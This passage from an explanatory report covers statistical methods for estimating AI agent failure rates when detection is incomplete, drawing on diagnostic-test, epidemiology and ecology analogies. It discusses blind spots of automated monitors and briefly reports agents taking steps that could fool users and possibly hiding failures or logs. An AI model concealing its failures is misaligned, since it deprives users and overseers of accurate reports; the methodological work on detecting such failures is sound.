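A drop in specificity from 99.5% to 99% cuts the estimate by more than two thirds. If the specificity is below 98.8%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, so either an input is wrong or the flagged share was unusually low by chance.

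Measuring specificity this precisely takes many labelled runs. Suppose people label 1,000 faultless runs and the monitor flags five of them. Its estimated specificity is 99.5%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 98.8% to 99.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be from almost zero to about 1.7%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.6.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is small, which means the monitor barely separates failures from faultless runs. If that value is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimated failure rate by ten points.

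### When people check only the flagged runs

A company can avoid much of this trouble by having people read every flagged run and discard the false alarms. It can then estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of confirmed failures by the product of the number of runs and the sensitivity. But it can't learn the sensitivity from flagged runs alone, because the failures that the monitor missed are all in the unflagged runs.

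Doctors face the same problem when most patients who get a biopsy are those with an abnormal scan. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
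| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But people with a normal scan were much less likely to have a biopsy, so most of the cancers it missed were not counted. A method by Begg and Greenes scales each group up to its full size, as in the last row. By this estimate, the scan detects 67 of about 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. Its specificity rises from 58% to 91%, because the patients without a biopsy were mostly healthy people with a normal scan.

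A company that estimated missed failures from the uncorrected 91% would greatly underestimate the true rate. It can apply the Begg–Greenes method by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. The sample should be random because the method assumes that only the monitor's result affects whether someone reads a transcript. If staff read unflagged transcripts mainly after complaints, they will find an unusually high share of failures, and the corrected sensitivity will be too low.

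The corrected rate is also unstable when people find few missed failures. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They found the same problem in a real study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because doctors had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

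Using a weaker check for unflagged cases doesn't solve the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the most reliable follow-up test. The researchers judged the other 74 by different evidence. A company would do something similar if it read flagged transcripts in full but assumed that unflagged runs had no failures unless a user complained. Its monitor's sensitivity and specificity would then both look higher than they are.

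### Correcting the verdicts of AI judges

Several recent papers apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to AI judges, models that grade the output of other models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for this purpose and estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a smaller set of human-labelled cases.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies. They estimated how often each of six models won, both from an AI judge's raw verdicts and with a correction based on human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The raw estimates were biased for all six models, and the correction removed most of the bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.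 But their average width was 18 to 27 percentage points, which is far too wide for estimating a 1% failure rate.

When failures are rare, human labels may be more useful for estimating the failure rate directly than for correcting an AI judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human grading of a random sample, given the same number of human labels. If 1% of cases are failures and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both would have to exceed about 99% for the corrected judge to be more precise. None of the seven judges they compared on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human grading, although the best came close.

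A company that uses a judge should label more faultless runs than failures. In the example with a 1.2% flagged share and 99.5% specificity, the variance formula gives a ratio of about 12 to 1. Most runs are faultless, so a small error in the false-alarm rate matters more than a similar error in the sensitivity.

When a company tests its monitor with planted failures, half the test cases might be failures, compared with 1% in real use. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works in this situation, while several alternatives become biased. However, the formula requires the monitor's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the test as in real use, and they may not be. In Lijo's experiment, for example, an AI model missed more errors when its instructions described errors as rare.

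Applying error rates measured on one kind of material to another is also risky. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. Their labelled examples included no pairs in which people had written both comments. They assumed the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

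An analyst who uses a monitor's error rates on agent runs to correct the failure rate observed in chats similarly assumes that the monitor's error rates are the same in both settings. As with human auditors, the analyst should estimate the monitor's error rates separately for chats and agent runs.

### When there are no reports

Dividing zero reports by *d* gives an estimated failure rate of zero, however small *d* is. A 95% upper limit is more useful, like the one of 3 / *k* for *k* audited runs without a failure, but it has to allow for failures that nobody reported. If we expect *n* × *r* × *d* reports, the chance of getting none is about e^(−*n* × *r* × *d*). It falls to 5% when we expect about three reports, so the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately

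3 / (*n* × *d*)

For 10,000 uses without a single report, the limits are:

| Detection probability (*d*) | Highest failure rate | Failures that may have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.075% | 7 or 8 |
| 0.136 | 0.22% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 60 |

The value 0.136 is the share of planted commands that testers refused in Anthropic's trial. The other values of *d* correspond to perfect detection and to chat and agents in the worked comparison. If a company received no reports from either 10,000 chats or 10,000 unattended runs, the limit would be eight times as high for agents as for chat.

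This limit is only as accurate as the value of *d*, and it is undefined if *d* is zero. The ordering agent's automated check flagged nothing in the batch of 100 conversations where Zhang and colleagues' reviewer confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true defect rate either, because a flagged share of zero always gives an estimate of zero or less.

The cause was that the company's automated check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge also graded the conversations, but the check ignored its notes and grades. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, and the check failed none. For defects outside the check's criteria, *d* was zero, so the company could not have estimated how common they were even from a million conversations without a flag.

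The 23 defects don't show how often real customers had problems, because the company generated the test conversations and included many difficult ones. But planting a single defect of the kind the judge kept noting would have shown that the automated check couldn't flag it.

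## When the detection probability is unknown or differs between failures

Someone outside a company usually can't plant failures or read its transcripts. A regulator might know how many failures users reported and roughly how many runs there were, but have only a vague idea of the detection probability *d*. It can still draw some conclusions by using a range of values for *d*.

### Bounds on the true rate

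In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Suppose users report 50 genuine failures in 100,000 agent runs, an observed rate of 0.05%. If we know nothing about the detection probability *d*, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 100%. If we know that *d* is between 0.02 and 0.5, the true rate is between 0.1% (0.05% / 0.5) and 2.5% (0.05% / 0.02).

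More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. With 5,000 reports from 10 million runs, it would still be 0.1% to 2.5%, because the uncertainty comes from *d*, not the sample size. With only 50 reports at the same reporting rate, sampling error would widen the range to about 0.07% to 3.3%.

Economists used such bounds early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) note that only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test by April 6, 2020. The test results alone showed almost nothing about everyone else. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since testing favoured those with symptoms. Combined with an assumption about test accuracy, this put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

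A company can make a similar assumption if it reads its most suspicious transcripts. Suppose staff read the 2,000 most suspicious of 100,000 runs and find failures in 60, or 3%. If the other 98,000 runs fail no more often than these, and staff recognised every failure they read, the overall failure rate is at most 3%. Without the assumption about the unread runs, the rate could be as high as 98%.

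Some assumptions determine much of the answer before any data are used. Manski and Molinari assumed that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative were infected. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, pointed out that no data could then bring the upper limit on the infection rate below 40%. Stoye instead assumed a range for the test's sensitivity, which doesn't directly restrict the infection rate, and got much lower upper limits. For the same reason, assuming a range for *d* is better than assuming that, say, 1% to 5% of unreported runs contain a failure.

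A narrower range for *d* gives a more useful answer but is harder to defend. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Sometimes the defensible range is too wide to be useful. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) advises analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. The range of 0.1% to 2.5% spans a factor of 25, so it is within this limit. If *d* could be as low as 0.001, the range would span a factor of 500 and exceed it.

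### The break-even value

Many people want to know only whether agents fail more often than chat. Suppose that chat's true rate is 0.5%, as in the previous section:

| Detection probability for agents (*d*) | True rate for agents | Compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | One fifth |
| 0.2 | 0.25% | Half |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | Equal |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | Twice |
| 0.02 | 2.5% | Five times |

Agents are worse than chat only if *d* is below 0.1. This break-even value is the observed rate for agents divided by the true rate for chat, or 0.05% / 0.5%. Published comparisons should include the break-even value so that readers can see which conclusion follows from their own estimate of *d*.

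Finding out whether *d* is below 0.1 is also easier than measuring it precisely. If a company plants 100 realistic failures and users report two, the 95% confidence interval for *d* is about 0.2% to 7%. The corrected rate for agents could then be anywhere from 0.7% to over 20%, all above chat's 0.5%.

If the true rate for chat is uncertain too, an analyst can state the break-even value as a ratio of the two values of *d*, without knowing either. In the earlier example, 100,000 chats produced 200 reports and 100,000 agent runs produced 50. Agents therefore fail more often if their failures are less than a quarter as likely to enter the record as chat failures. The counts vary by chance, so a ratio close to a quarter would not show which fails more often.

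### Why one average misleads

The detection probability also differs between loud failures, such as a deleted production database, and quiet ones. Suppose the 50 reports consist of 40 loud failures and 10 quiet ones:

| | Reports | Detection probability (*d*) | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 40 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Quiet | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Total | 50 | | 1,080 |

If the company had planted only loud failures, it would know only their detection probability, 0.5. Dividing all 50 reports by 0.5 would give an estimate of 100 failures, less than a tenth of the total.

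Averaging *d* over the reports underestimates the number of failures. If forty reports have a *d* of 0.5 and ten have a *d* of 0.01, the average is about 0.4, which gives 124 failures. The average is too high because most of the failures with a low *d* are missing from the reports. The average over all 1,080 failures is 50 / 1,080, or about 0.046, but the company can calculate it only after correcting each group separately.

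Even that average gives an accurate estimate only while the mix of failures stays the same. If loud failures doubled to 160 and quiet ones stayed at 1,000, the company would expect 90 reports. Dividing by 0.046 would give about 1,940 failures, an apparent rise of 80%, when the real rise would be 7%.

The separate correction is very imprecise, because each quiet report counts as 100 failures. Chance could easily have produced as few as five reports or as many as 18 instead of ten, so the number of quiet failures could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800. If *d* for quiet failures were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the estimate would double.

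Biologists have the same difficulty when some animals are harder to catch than others. According to *Estimation of capture probabilities using generalized estimating equations and mixed effects approaches*, ignoring these differences can seriously bias population estimates, and the total can't be determined without strong assumptions about how the chances of capture vary. Researchers can partly correct for this with observable traits, such as an animal's age or weight. For agent failures, an analyst might use the type of action, whether data disappeared, and whether anyone outside the company was affected. But two failures that match on all of these can still differ in how likely people are to notice them.

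### Severity and concealment

Severe failures often do visible damage and make the news, so they tend to have a higher *d* and make up a larger share of recorded failures than of all failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 failures are severe, and *d* is 0.5 for those and 0.01 for the rest. The record would contain about ten severe failures and ten minor ones, so about half of the recorded failures would be severe, compared with 2% of all failures.

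The World Health Organization's early COVID-19 figures had this problem. In March 2020 its director-general said that about 3.4% of people with reported cases had died. Because many people with the disease were not counted, Manski and Molinari treat this as an upper limit on the death rate, provided the deaths were recorded accurately.

Severity can also lower *d* if someone hides the failure. An employee who let an agent delete customer records may have more reason to keep quiet than one whose agent wrote a clumsy email. Agents can hide things too. In METR's list of 44 incidents, five agents took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, though none erased its logs. If people or agents hid the 20 severe failures in the example so well that *d* fell to 0.005, the expected number on record would be 0.1, so the record would probably contain none.

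An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that *d* rises with severity. Planted failures may not show whether it does, because how often people catch an openly destructive command in a test is weak evidence of how often they catch an agent that covers up what it did.

### Failures with no chance of detection

Reweighting cannot recover failures with a *d* of zero, and if the range for *d* extends down to zero, the true rate could be as high as 100%. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes the general point that estimating a total from incomplete lists requires an assumption about how the cases on the lists relate to those on none of them. If that assumption is wrong, more data from the same lists won't correct the error.

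Self-driving cars show what a different source can reveal. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared media reports about these cars in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had no self-driving car incident in 54% of months, while the companies reported at least one collision every month.

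Even in months when the database had entries, it was a poor guide to the number of collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation. The sources cover different events, since the database favours high-profile cases and isn't limited to California, but no fixed multiplier could have converted one count into the other. Abraham and colleagues say that a lack of recorded incidents isn't evidence that none occurred.

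Finding failures that have no chance of entering the record requires a new method of inspection. A random audit gives every run some chance of inspection, but it finds a failure only if the transcript shows it. If an agent could erase part of its log, the company would need evidence the agent can't reach, such as network traffic or a separate copy of the database. If the shop's transcript doesn't show that two merged records belonged to different people, the owner could phone a random sample of the customers whose records were merged.

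### Failures that come to light late

Some failures that are missing from the record today will enter it later. Suppose that 100 failures from each quarter will eventually come to light, but only half of them within three months of the quarter's end. An analyst who counts the previous year's failures at the end of March would find:

| Quarter in which the failure happened | Failures known so far | Share usually known by this point | Corrected count |
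|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| April to June | 85 | 85% | 100 |
| July to September | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| October to December | 50 | 50% | 100 |

Known failures fall by almost half over the year, even though nothing has improved. The analyst has to double the latest count before comparing it with the final totals for older quarters.

Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the data as a triangle, because each day has had one day less than the day before it for reports to arrive. The model uses past delays to estimate the missing reports. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (2020) makes the same correction to Swedish figures and warns policymakers about "dangerous illusory downward trends".

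The method requires the date a failure happened and the date it entered the record. Incident databases often lack the date of the failure. Allmendinger and colleagues found a reported start date for the harm in only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents.

Reporting delays also differ between kinds of incident. Abraham and colleagues give a mean delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars and a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. A few very late reports can raise a mean well above the median, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a correction based on the car incidents would probably inflate recent deepfake counts.

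The mpox model assumes that no reports arrive after a chosen maximum delay. A six-month maximum would have excluded the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic found in August. Past delays also become a poor guide to current ones when monitoring improves. If a company used to find half of its failures within three months and now finds 80%, an analyst who still doubles the latest count will turn 80 known failures into an estimate of 160 instead of 100, and the agent will appear less reliable when only the monitoring has changed.

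Nowcasting estimates only the failures that will eventually be detected. If only one failure in five is ever detected, the 100 in each quarter represent 500 actual failures, and the analyst has to make that correction separately.

### When a product's default settings change

Comparing one product over time doesn't require knowing *d* if *d* is constant, because it cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues say that stable biases cancel between periods only if the measurement method stays fixed. A change in default settings can break that condition overnight.

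Suppose a coding agent's default changes from asking users for permission to using an automated check. The agent does 100,000 runs in the quarter before the change and 100,000 in the quarter after, and user reports of failures fall from 100 to 40. The check may have prevented many failures. But users also see fewer prompts and may pay less attention to what the agent does, so they may notice a smaller share of the failures that remain.

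| Detection probability after the change, relative to before | Change in the true rate |
|---|---|
| The same | Down 60% |
| Half | Down 20% |
| 40% | None |
| 30% | Up 33% |

The break-even value here is 40%, so the true failure rate fell only if users are still more than 40% as likely to report a failure as they were before.

The same change could make a different record grow if a company logs every dangerous command stopped by a person or the automated check. In the trial with planted commands, testers refused 143 and auto mode blocked 937. The company's count could therefore rise more than sixfold after the switch, even if the agent attempted the same commands.

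A company can measure how a change shifts detection by planting the same failures before and after it. Outsiders can at least mark the date of the change on any chart and avoid drawing a trend across it. They can also compare users who get the new default at different times, as when auto mode reached different Claude Code plans on different dates. However, people on different plans may do different work, and those who choose to keep the old setting may be more careful than other users.

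### Whether a guess is better than no correction

Critics can object that a correction based on a guessed *d* makes a weak count look scientific. One analyst might assume a *d* of 0.05 and report that agents fail in 1% of runs, twice as often as chat, while another might assume 0.2 and report a rate of 0.25%, half that of chat. Manski calls such contradictory results "dueling certitudes" and warns that researchers can choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want. Manski and Molinari call it "misguided" to publish single estimates that rest on poorly justified assumptions.

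But leaving the counts uncorrected also involves an assumption. Someone who compares 50 agent reports with 200 chat reports and concludes that chat fails four times as often has assumed that *d* is the same for both. Someone who treats 0.05% as the true failure rate of agents has assumed that *d* is 1. Manski similarly criticizes researchers for assuming that data are missing at random, which is simple but seldom believable when nobody controlled what went missing. Because people inspect chats and unattended runs so differently, assuming equal detection is harder to defend than reporting a wide range.

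The objection is therefore a good reason not to publish a single corrected rate based on a guess, but it doesn't justify relying on the raw comparison. A range is better, although its limits can be guesses too. An analyst can make the limits harder to manipulate by choosing them before seeing the counts, explaining where they came from, and publishing the uncorrected figures with the range. The break-even ratio requires no such guesses because it is calculated from the counts alone.

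Wide ranges also have critics. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later judged the resulting limits on error too large to be useful. Yet a wide range can be enough for a decision. Suppose a company knows only that between 100 and 2,500 of its 100,000 runs will fail, at $20 per failure, and that a $10,000 monitor would prevent all these losses. Buying the monitor wastes $8,000 if there are only 100 failures, while not buying it loses $40,000 more than necessary if there are 2,500. Manski recommends choosing the option with the smaller worst-case regret (the amount lost unnecessarily), which here means buying the monitor.
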